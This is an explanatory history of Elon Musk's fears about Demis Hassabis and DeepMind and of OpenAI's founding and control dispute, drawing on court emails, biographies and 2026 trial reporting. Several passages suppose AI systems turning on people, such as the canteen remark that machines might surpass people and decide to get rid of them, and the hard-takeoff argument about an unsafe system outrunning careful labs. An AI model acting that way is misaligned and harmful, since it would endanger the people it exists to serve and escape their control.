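# Elon Musk's concerns about Demis Hassabis and DeepMind in the founding of OpenAI

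## Musk, Hassabis and DeepMind before OpenAI, 2012 to August 2015

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was an early investor in DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence laboratory. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, against Musk's wishes. In late 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, partly because he feared what DeepMind would do inside Google.

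Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's best-known founder, is a neuroscientist and former video-game designer who was once the world's second-best chess player under 14. He started the laboratory in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and later won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The three wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Musk came to believe that whoever controlled AGI might control much else.

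### The lawsuit and its documents

Much of the first-hand evidence about Musk's fears is public only because he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He filed suit in California state court in February 2024, then started over in federal court that August with Musk v. Altman. He accused them of turning a charity to which he had given about $38 million into a business that enriched them.

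OpenAI (2024) replied within a week, in a March 5 blog post signed by Brockman, Altman and three colleagues. The post quoted Musk's emails to argue that he had accepted the need for a for-profit company and had wanted full control of it. In November 2024 Musk's lawyers filed a much larger batch of emails as evidence. A month later OpenAI (2024) published a second post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, with more emails and some text messages. OpenAI redacted names and whole passages in it, including two passages in a February 2016 email in which Musk guessed at DeepMind's chances of success. The trial, in Oakland in April and May 2026, added three weeks of testimony and more exhibits.

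For two years, each side chose what to make public to help it win an argument about OpenAI's corporate structure. Neither had any reason to publish an email that hurt its position, so the absence of a remark from the published emails proves little. Hassabis was not a party to the case, and most of the remarks about him became public only because they were in emails published for other reasons.

The emails that came out in 2024 begin in May 2015, when Altman proposed to Musk the laboratory that became OpenAI. Evidence for the earlier years, including the first meetings, the investment and the fight over DeepMind's sale, comes largely from what the participants told journalists and biographers long afterwards.

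The trial also did not settle whether Musk's fears were sincere or well founded, because the jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not decide the accusations themselves, as The Decoder (2026) reported from the verdict form. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Each claim was in time only if the harm occurred after a cut-off date, which The American Bazaar gives as August 5, 2021 for the first claim, August 5, 2022 for the second and November 14, 2021 for the third.

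Judge Gonzalez Rogers had kept the broader subject of AI's dangers out of the trial. When Musk's lawyer asked him what the worst was that AI could do, he said it could kill everyone, and she told him not to make any more statements like that. On the day of the verdict, Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He would first have to challenge the jury's finding on timing, which Gonzalez Rogers had said was supported by substantial evidence.

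### First meetings and Musk's investment

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that draws on interviews with more than 80 people, describes how Hassabis went to a cocktail party at the investor Peter Thiel's San Francisco house in 2010. He had spent a year preparing and, knowing that Thiel loved chess, planned to use the game to get his attention. Thiel and his venture firm soon invested £1.4 million in DeepMind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher and a leading figure among the people who worried about where AI might lead, had made the introduction. DeepMind's founders shared some of that worry, but they also believed that understanding the risks made them the right people to build the technology. Musk and Altman would make roughly the same case for OpenAI five years later.

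Hassabis met Musk in about 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, which had also invested in SpaceX. Hassabis then got a tour of the SpaceX factory, and the two men had lunch in the canteen among the rockets.

There are two accounts of what they said there. In Isaacson's (2023) account, from *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, adapted from his biography of Musk, Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation ended human life on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines might surpass people and decide to get rid of them. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. In the account by Metz and colleagues, Musk talked about overpopulation and other dangers, and Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists to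 Mars and destroy them there. In this second account, the distance to Mars would protect colonists from an asteroid hitting Earth but might not protect them from AI.

In both versions of the canteen conversation, Hassabis warns Musk about the danger of AI, and Musk is taken aback. A reader who knows only the later emails might assume the reverse, that Musk had to warn a DeepMind that was careless about the danger.

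Musk invested in DeepMind soon afterwards. Isaacson says he put in $5 million to monitor what the company was doing. Metz and colleagues give no sum and say he wanted to be closer to the creation of the technology. The first motive suggests worry, while the second may simply be excitement, and Musk could easily have felt both. The investment broke his informal rule against putting money into companies he did not run. It let him see DeepMind's work but, as he found out a year or two later, gave him no say in who owned the company.

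### The contest over DeepMind's sale

Musk may have helped bring about the sale of DeepMind to Google that he then tried to stop. By Isaacson's account, a few weeks after the canteen conversation, Musk described DeepMind to his close friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, says Musk bragged to Page about his investment, which possibly prompted Google to buy the company. The Times history does not give Musk that role, and says Page wanted DeepMind after seeing a demonstration of its program teaching itself to play old Atari video games. The accounts are compatible, since Page could have heard about DeepMind from Musk and then wanted to buy it because of the demonstration.

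Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, and he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. But in late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at Toronto, and two of his students put themselves up for auction, after their neural network had astonished the field by how well it recognised objects in photographs. DeepMind joined the bidding but soon dropped out, and Google won the three researchers for $44 million. Hassabis concluded that a small laboratory could not keep its researchers when larger companies could pay so much, and that he had to sell DeepMind.

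Google and Facebook both wanted DeepMind. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders set two conditions for any buyer:

- Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.
- An independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee its AGI technology.

Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders a bigger payout but refused the conditions. Google offered $650 million and got the company. Hassabis has since explained in an interview with Fortune why he turned down the higher offer. He gave up money for the conditions, which is some evidence that he meant them, but not evidence of whether Google would keep them.

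Isaacson writes that Musk heard about Google's deal to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013 and was dismayed. According to the Times history, Google and Facebook were interested in buying the company by the end of 2012. If both dates are right, Musk learned of the interest about a year late, although he was a regular guest at the house of Google's Larry Page. He and Luke Nosek, a friend and fellow investor, tried to raise the money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a Skype call to Hassabis. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Google announced the purchase in January 2014.

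If Isaacson has the words right, Musk's fear at the end of 2013 was about who owned DeepMind, and not yet about Hassabis, who ran it. On that call Musk was trying to rescue Hassabis from Page, an appeal he would not have made to someone he saw as the threat.

According to the *Book review*, Mallaby offers little explanation of why Hassabis turned Musk down. The review infers that Google could credibly promise enough computing power, while Musk, without Thiel's backing, did not look sure of finding the money. It adds that other sources conflict on whether Google's offer or Musk's would have left DeepMind with more autonomy. The doubt about money looks less decisive in hindsight, because OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough to work outside Google, though with difficulty. But they did so after the technology had shown what it could do, whereas in 2013 DeepMind had Atari games to show.

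The reviewer also thinks that Musk turned against Hassabis in 2014 because of this rejection. This is a thirdhand interpretation of Musk's feelings, and no email of his from that year is available to check it against. Metz and colleagues make a similar claim when they write that Musk built his own laboratory because he was convinced Page was wrong and was angry at losing DeepMind. It is very hard to tell from outside whether fear or a grudge drove Musk, since both could have led him to the same actions. He would have tried to buy DeepMind whether he honestly thought Google a dangerous owner or just wanted the company.

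### The quarrel with Larry Page

By the time of the sale, Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade. Musk often slept at Page's house in Palo Alto when he was in Silicon Valley. "He's kind of homeless," Page once said, a remark Fortune (2023) quoted when reporting that the two no longer spoke. On those visits Musk repeatedly raised the dangers of AI, almost obsessively according to Isaacson, and Page repeatedly dismissed them.

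The argument peaked at one of Musk's birthday parties, in the Napa Valley. According to Isaacson, Musk said that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans and make them irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why that would matter. He said that if machines one day surpassed people in intelligence, and even in consciousness, that would be the next stage of evolution. Musk answered that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe that nobody should allow to go out. Page thought this sentimental and asked why consciousness would be worth less in a machine, if a machine could have it too. When he called Musk a "specist", somebody biased in favour of his own species, Musk said that yes, he was pro-human.

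In Metz and colleagues' account, Page described a digital utopia in which people would merge with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Musk said that if that happened, humanity was doomed. Their account also includes the insult, spelled slightly differently, and Musk later called it "the last straw".

Musk and Page disagreed about values more than forecasts. Both thought it likely enough to be worth arguing about that machines would overtake people. Page's view, as others report it, has a serious philosophical core, because anyone who thinks consciousness gives a life its worth needs a further reason to prefer human consciousness. At the party, Musk offered only loyalty to humans. He still had cause for alarm, because the head of the company with the strongest AI researchers in the world seemed to be saying that he did not much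 mind the outcome safety measures were meant to prevent. Engineering skill at DeepMind could not have resolved that worry. Musk still cited it a decade later, saying in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2023) that he had grown alarmed at Page's indifference to AI safety and at how much of the field's talent Google had gathered, especially after it bought DeepMind.

Accounts differ on when this party took place. Isaacson says 2013. Metz and colleagues say it was in July 2015, at a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday, and the Times interviewed two of the guests. If the quarrel happened in 2013, it came before the sale and explains why Musk tried so hard to stop Page from acquiring DeepMind. If it happened in 2015, Musk had already failed to stop the sale, and the party was the immediate prelude to OpenAI.

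The Times's date is better documented, because the paper names the birthday and the guests. But the idea of a rival laboratory cannot have come from the 2015 party, since Altman had already proposed it to Musk in May. If Musk said the words attributed to him on the Skype call, he already distrusted Page on AI at the end of 2013. Perhaps Musk and Page had the same argument many times over several years, and people remember different occasions.

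### The safety board's only meeting

The board that DeepMind's founders had demanded as a condition of the sale took more than a year and a half to meet. Metz and colleagues at the Times, who call it an ethics board, cite three people familiar with the first meeting and date it to August 14, 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson calls the same body a "safety council" and says those present included Musk, Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. He places the meeting before Musk's conversation about AI with President Obama in May 2015, but the exact date in the Times is probably more reliable.

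The board was meant to ensure that DeepMind's technology did no harm under Google's ownership. According to Isaacson, Musk decided that the board was "basically bullsh-t". Isaacson mentions no decision from the meeting, and the board never met again.

The guest list partly explains why. DeepMind's founders had asked for independent overseers, but three of the five people Isaacson names would have been supervising themselves: Page and Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive and chairman, and Hassabis, who ran DeepMind. Musk also no longer had any formal hold on DeepMind, because Google had bought the whole company, including his shares. He made a profit on the sale, but it did not make him any happier, and he could now only offer advice that Page was free to ignore.

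Relations at the meeting were also bad. If the Times has its dates right, the birthday quarrel was only about a month old, and the friendship ended that summer. Musk was also a strange choice of overseer by then, because he had been discussing a competing laboratory with Altman since May. Hoffman would later sit on OpenAI's board. The board had access to DeepMind's plans for AGI while at least one of its members was thinking about how to build AGI first, so Google would have had good reason to stop sharing those plans even if it had taken the board seriously. Musk had stopped expecting independent oversight from inside Google, though DeepMind's founders kept looking for some form of it in the years that followed.

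## The founding of OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, May 2015 to 2016

The idea for OpenAI came from Altman, who was then running Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in young start-ups. On the evening of May 25, 2015, he emailed Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit but pay its researchers as a start-up would. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Both messages are in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes emails from court filings.

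On June 24 Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", which Altman thought was the safest version of the future because it spread power around. Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The plan responded to the fear that Google would control AGI alone, though five trustees picked by Altman would not have spread control very widely. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*.

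Musk had agreed to Altman's plan seven weeks before DeepMind's safety board met in August 2015, which counts against the claim in Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* that he founded OpenAI with what he had learned at that meeting. But his commitment did grow after the summer. In October, when Altman suggested a $100 million commitment, Musk wanted to settle governance first, because he did not want to pay for something that went in the wrong direction. By November he was offering whatever time would be useful, even if it took time away from SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". A disappointing board meeting is a plausible reason for the change, as is the quarrel with Page.

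There is less evidence that Musk used inside knowledge. The published emails from 2015 are about pay, governance, names and recruits, and barely mention DeepMind's research. The closest thing to evidence is in the same November exchange, where Musk suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind", as "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He could have formed that view of DeepMind at the August meeting, but could just as easily have formed it earlier, as an investor.

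Brockman had a less combative idea of the project than Musk. On November 22 he told Musk that he hoped to enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, rather than any one company. In an email that OpenAI published in its March 2024 post, Musk replied that evening that they should announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The next day he told Brockman that he was going back and forth on the name "Freemind", according to emails in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). He also liked "Freeman", which reminded him of the hero of the video game Half-Life and sounded like what they were trying to achieve, "maximum freedom of action for humanity".

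### Page or Hassabis

On April 28, 2026, his first day on the witness stand, Musk testified that OpenAI essentially happened because of a discussion in which Larry Page called him a "specieist" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026; Roytburg, Fortune, 2026). He told the jury that Google at the time had all the money, all the computers and all the talent.

Brockman, testifying a week later, said that Musk had talked about Hassabis "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "very consistent and fixated" on him. The first thing he recalled Musk asking at a dinner about AI with him and Altman was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" The quotations come from Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a copy of a Verge article.

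Each man's testimony helped his own side. Musk was suing over the alleged betrayal of a charity, and the story about Page gave that charity a noble beginning. OpenAI wanted the jury to see Musk as so keen to beat a rival that he would have accepted a for-profit company to do it. Brockman described him that way too, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's blog post *OpenAI lawyer methodically dissects Elon Musk’s case via Greg Brockman testimony* (2026), which judged Brockman a calm and credible witness. He was answering OpenAI's own lawyer about a dinner years earlier. The Verge reported from the courtroom that Brockman also said Altman was around much more often than Musk in the early days, so he was generalising from a limited number of conversations.

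Even if Brockman remembered the dinner perfectly, Musk only asked whether Hassabis was evil. He may have wanted to know what other people in AI thought of Hassabis, but he had probably begun to wonder himself.

The emails from 2015 and 2016 name Google and DeepMind much more often than either man. In April 2016 a journalist asked about Mark Zuckerberg's remark that fears of AI were hysterical. Musk told his chief of staff, Sam Teller, to answer that the wise course was to make sure AI's power was "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI.

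Page probably worried Musk more than Hassabis did at first. Page owned the laboratory that Musk feared, and in 2013 Musk had tried to keep Hassabis from coming under his control. But Page does not seem to have been the one building AGI, and as DeepMind advanced, Musk had more reason to ask what Hassabis wanted. By the time of Brockman's dinner, Musk no longer saw Hassabis only as someone to rescue from Google.

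### The contest for Ilya Sutskever

OpenAI needed at least one researcher whom others would follow. It hired Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students who had joined Google with Geoffrey Hinton after the 2012 auction that DeepMind lost. Mollman (2023) reports in *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* that Musk played a key role in recruiting him.

In pre-trial testimony on September 26, 2025, Musk called Sutskever the most crucial recruit. He said that Sutskever changed his mind several times, while Page, Google's other founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis "did everything they could" to keep him. When Sutskever finally chose OpenAI, Page stopped speaking to Musk and had not spoken to him since, according to the passages in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. This does not quite fit Musk's better-known story, in which Page's insult was the last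 straw. It also dates the break to December 2015, months after the summer when, according to the Times, the friendship ended. Page may have seen the break as a falling-out over the loss of a star researcher to a friend, rather than over the fate of humanity.

Recruiting continued until the last hours before the announcement. At 11:30 on the morning of December 11, Altman emailed Musk that he had just heard DeepMind was going to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone in OpenAI the next day to try to kill it. He wrote that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main annual conference, and that he wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes and offered to call anyone who was wavering. At 12:15, with the announcement due at 1:30, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

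Altman was passing on a rumour about DeepMind's plans, and the published emails do not show whether the offers ever came. But OpenAI took the threat seriously. In February, Brockman told Musk that the day after the launch OpenAI had raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. The same email lists what competitors were paying, and DeepMind's pay looks fairly low. It had offered one of OpenAI's researchers about $250,000 a year, while Facebook had verbally offered another about $1.25 million.

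Sutskever earned much more, receiving over $1.9 million from OpenAI in 2016, and said he had turned down offers several times as large, according to The Verge (2024). Similar bidding had persuaded Hassabis to sell DeepMind. OpenAI kept its founding team that winter, but it had a billionaire's promise to cover any shortfall.

Musk wrote to the new staff that afternoon that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side. Altman had reported the same mood a few hours earlier, with people joking that DeepMind could go ahead and make its offers because it did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

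### "One mind to rule the world"

Ten weeks later Musk was worried that OpenAI was moving too slowly. On February 19, 2016, he wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" went up every year. He thought it might not pass 50% in two to three years but would probably pass 10%. DeepMind had announced in late January that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player at Go, a board game that had long been too hard for computers.

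Musk was not an AI researcher, and parts of the email, which OpenAI later published, suggest that he underestimated how much work was left. He was surprised that the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts", which did not sound very hard to him. Sutskever replied later that morning that solving concepts would not be enough to produce AI, because other problems also had to be solved. Musk also said he preferred to overestimate competitors, so he may have done so deliberately here. His view of Google's strength had better support. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015.

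Two days later Brockman asked Musk how much to pay two researchers he hoped to hire. Early on February 22 Musk told him to offer more, because without the best people in the world OpenAI would "get whipped" by DeepMind. He added, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," and said that if DeepMind won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He said DeepMind was obviously making major progress, as it should with so much talent.

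Musk did not explain the phrase. He may have meant a single AI system so capable that it would end up running everything. The word "mind" suggests this, and three days earlier he had used "a deep mind" for a machine that DeepMind might create. A single dominant system would also be the opposite of the approach OpenAI described. In March 2016 Brockman wrote in a draft answer for Wired magazine that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check, and Musk said the draft sounded good when Brockman sent it to him.

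Musk could also have been thinking of a company. In the email he feared that "they" would win, and in April he said OpenAI existed to prevent control by "any one company or person". His earlier joke about one ring also fits this reading, because the ring in Tolkien's novels is an instrument of power whose danger depends a good deal on who has it.

PC Gamer takes the phrase to be about Hassabis, and says that Musk and others attributed this philosophy to him personally. The best support for that is Brockman's testimony, along with a September 2017 email in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his concern about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". But both are other people's descriptions of what Musk believed. Musk himself wrote "their" philosophy in February 2016, nineteen months before that email, and did not mention Hassabis.

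The words most naturally refer to a single AI system. Anyone who expected such a system would also worry about the company that built it and the person who ran that company, so Musk may never have distinguished between the three. He also did not quote anyone at DeepMind who held this philosophy. When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they had asked for outside oversight of their AGI work, which would have been an odd request from people who planned to use AGI to rule the world.

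On December 8, 2015, three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft opening for the announcement. Musk wrote that OpenAI would spread AI as widely as possible, as "an extension of all individual human wills", so that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated" and would develop towards the future desired by "the sum of humanity". Altman's version, sent an hour later, kept the reference to individual wills but dropped the one to the sum of humanity. It said that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few", which referred more plainly than Musk's wording to the people who would hold that power.

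Musk also assumed in his draft that using AI to strengthen everybody's will would produce what humanity as a whole wanted. Neither man addressed in the drafts the problem that people want incompatible things and some want to do harm. The drafts were partly a recruiting advertisement, and Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent.

In another 2016 email, to Brockman and Sutskever, Musk called a dinner "extremely alarming". Digitpatrox describes it as a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding. "They are playing the Super Bowl and we are playing the Puppy Bowl," Musk wrote, comparing American football's championship game with a television show in which puppies play on a toy pitch. He wrote that OpenAI would have to improve dramatically or lose badly. Digitpatrox gives only the year of the email, and The Verge's list of exhibits released up to May 1,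 2026 does not include it. February is a reasonable guess, since both programmes air early that month and Musk's other anxious emails about DeepMind date from then. This is the closest he came in these early emails to writing that Hassabis himself had frightened him, although the description of the dinner as "with Demis" is the journalist's. In the quoted lines, Musk says that DeepMind was far ahead, which could have alarmed him even if Hassabis meant well.

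### Hassabis's warning about open-sourcing

Hassabis had his own worries about OpenAI, and he emailed Musk about them on January 2, 2016, three weeks after the launch. Musk, Altman and others had been giving interviews praising open-sourcing, the practice of publishing an AI system's code or research so that anyone can use it. Hassabis wrote that he presumed Musk realised this was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". He said there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous and in fact may increase the risk to the world". Hassabis's name was redacted in published versions of the email until the 2026 trial. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) has the text of the exhibit.

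The Verge's list and the Digitpatrox copy both misquote the exhibit's "the safety problem" as "the AI problem". This makes it less clear that Hassabis was telling Musk that OpenAI's remedy for dangerous AI could make AI more dangerous.

For the more obvious arguments, he sent Musk a link to *Should AI Be Open?*, a December 17, 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues within minutes, and Sutskever summarized the post for them. He wrote that it was concerned with a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system starts to improve so fast that nobody has time to react. If this can happen, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware could exploit OpenAI's decision to publish everything it knows. They could use its science to build an unsafe system, which would take off while a careful laboratory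 was still doing the extra work of making its own system safe.

The argument is a serious problem for the balance of power OpenAI hoped for. AI systems can restrain one another only while they are about equally capable, and in a hard takeoff the first one to start improving leaves the rest behind, even if everybody had the same code the day before. The objection is much weaker if AI improves gradually, because others have time to catch up or respond. Hassabis and Musk could therefore both have been sincere about safety and still disagreed about publishing, depending on how fast each expected the last stage of AI development to go.

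Sutskever did not dispute the argument. He replied that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

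The one-word reply, sent in five minutes, is weak evidence of careful thought, but it was consistent with the founders' discussions of limits on openness from the start. Altman's June 2015 plan included an ongoing discussion of what to open-source and what to withhold. In October he proposed a safety board for OpenAI, initially made up of himself and Musk, to act as a "second key" before the release of anything dangerous. In March 2016 Musk also approved Brockman's answer to Wired that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk's private position was more cautious than the interviews Hassabis had complained about.

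Sutskever's answer addressed the danger of publishing, but it weakened OpenAI's claim to be different from DeepMind. If a laboratory keeps its science to itself and promises everyone the benefits, the public has to trust the people in charge, and Musk was not willing to trust Google on those terms. The exhibit contains no reply from Musk to Hassabis, who had asked for his counter-arguments.

Google also had a commercial reason to dislike open-sourcing. In May 2016 Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak to him, apparently because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed AI was wrong. Brockman planned to reassure them that OpenAI had no problem with companies keeping their work proprietary, and said it might earn revenue itself one day. Musk wanted to know who had called. Google's commercial interest does not weaken Hassabis's argument, which OpenAI's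 own chief researcher had accepted, but a rival's request to publish less was likely to meet some suspicion.

Musk had some doubts about the project. When he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early supercomputer in April 2016, he described OpenAI as a nonprofit for developing safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". By December he was more worried about OpenAI's pace. He wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that he was concerned OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He added that making it a nonprofit might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move, because the sense of urgency was "not as high".

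## The dispute over control of OpenAI and Musk's departure, 2017 to 2019

By mid-2017 OpenAI's researchers had decided that their greatest need was hardware. They were training a program to play Dota 2, an online battle game, and it improved as they gave it more computing power. On June 12 Sutskever emailed Musk to explain why this favoured Google. Until recently, owners of large computer clusters could run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university laboratory could keep up. Now engineers could link hundreds of chips and run one experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. He wrote that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, within a month or two. OpenAI published this email, like most of the 2017 correspondence, in its December 2024 post.

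In a July memo, Sutskever compared OpenAI's 600 GPUs with Google's much larger supply. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo. He thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, but Musk's donations ultimately totaled only about $38 million. He also thought AGI might be six to eight years away, which helps explain why the founders soon argued so intensely over board seats.

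Musk had wondered as early as December 2016 whether the non-profit was a mistake. After a meeting on July 13, 2017, Brockman reported that Musk thought the non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be. On August 11 OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and that night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step. He, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever accepted that a company could raise money that a charity could not, but they had not settled who would run the company.

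### Musk's terms

In late August Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk and his go-between with OpenAI, met Brockman and Sutskever and reported their concerns to Musk. According to The Verge, which lists her notes among the exhibits, they would accept Musk having more control if he put in more time, but they insisted on "an ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, with power spread out after the first two or three years. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

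Messages between Zilis and Brockman in early September describe Musk as fairly firm about owning 50 to 60%. One table of shareholdings from that month gave him 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, called it Sutskever and Brockman's proposal, so at that point they were ready to let Musk own most of the company. Musk also wanted to be chief executive.

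According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a blog post from the run-up to the trial, Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past, and when the others raised succession, he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published no notes from 2017 to support that remark, but it did publish notes of a September call in which Musk says he wants the new company to be "essentially philanthropic" and the non-profit to survive in some form.

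Sutskever suggested a board with three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman, so votes could have tied three to three. At 12:40 a.m. on September 13, Musk replied that he should have four seats, which would give him a majority of four to three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

Musk expected the board to grow to twelve members, or more likely sixteen if it ended up deciding the fate of the world. His four seats would be a third of a board of twelve and a quarter of a board of sixteen, and he called a quarter his minimum comfort level. Adding just one director would have ended his majority, leaving him with four of eight seats.

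But the same email set a rule that all but one of the existing directors had to agree to add another. On a board of seven that means six votes, so any two directors could refuse an eighth. If Musk's four appointees voted together, they could have kept the board at seven, and kept his majority, indefinitely. This is an inference, as Musk did not write that he would use the rule this way. He may not have noticed that he could, since he also wrote that he was "super tired" and did not want to overcomplicate things. Any two of the other three founders could also have used the rule to stop Musk from filling the board with allies.

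Much of the email reads as if Musk expected to share power. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone they invited onto the board opposed them. But Brockman and Sutskever had asked in August for a guarantee with a time limit, and Musk offered only a prediction. Two days after the email, on Musk's instructions, Birchall registered a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

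### The "AGI dictatorship" email

On September 20 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. The two wrote that while considering their final commitment the day before, they had realised they were making a mistake. They had kept quiet about several concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners. They still badly wanted to work with Musk, and offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire.

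Their main objection was that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want that, but he had also said he needed to be chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. He had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI.

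They reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was to bring about a good future and to stop anyone from gaining absolute power through AGI. They added, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could choose to "become a dictator", especially when they could create one that avoided this possibility.

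This argument does not depend on either Musk or Hassabis being a bad man. Musk had said in 2016 that no one company or person should control AI. If that was a reason to oppose Google regardless of Hassabis's intentions, Musk's own good intentions could not justify his terms. He might have answered that a small company trying to catch up with Google needed one person who could decide quickly, and that he meant to give up his majority anyway. Brockman and Sutskever did not describe the better structure they had in mind.

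In the same email, they also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They admitted that they had not pressed the question of control because of the prospect of making money in two or three years.

Sutskever and Brockman wrote the phrase "AGI dictatorship", which is often credited to Musk, in an email describing Musk's fear to him. The Tech Emails Files, an index of trial documents, lists the email under Sutskever's name. Musk's lawyers filed the email in court in November 2024, seven years after it was written, and OpenAI republished it the next month in a post attacking Musk.

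The email is still good evidence that Musk feared what Hassabis might do. Its writers had worked with Musk for almost two years and had nothing to gain by misstating his view to him. It is harder to know whether he would have chosen so strong a word. "So do we" is weaker evidence of what the writers believed, because they were giving bad news to a man they hoped to keep and had good reason to stress what they had in common. They mentioned nothing that Hassabis had done to justify the suspicion.

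Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He would not fund it until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. He had already held back his usual quarterly $5 million in August. He did not mention Hassabis or answer the argument about control, but he wrote the reply in anger and within nine minutes, so it is weak evidence of what he accepted. In a second message he withdrew the terms they had been discussing. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit, and on September 22 Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it.

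### The Tesla proposal

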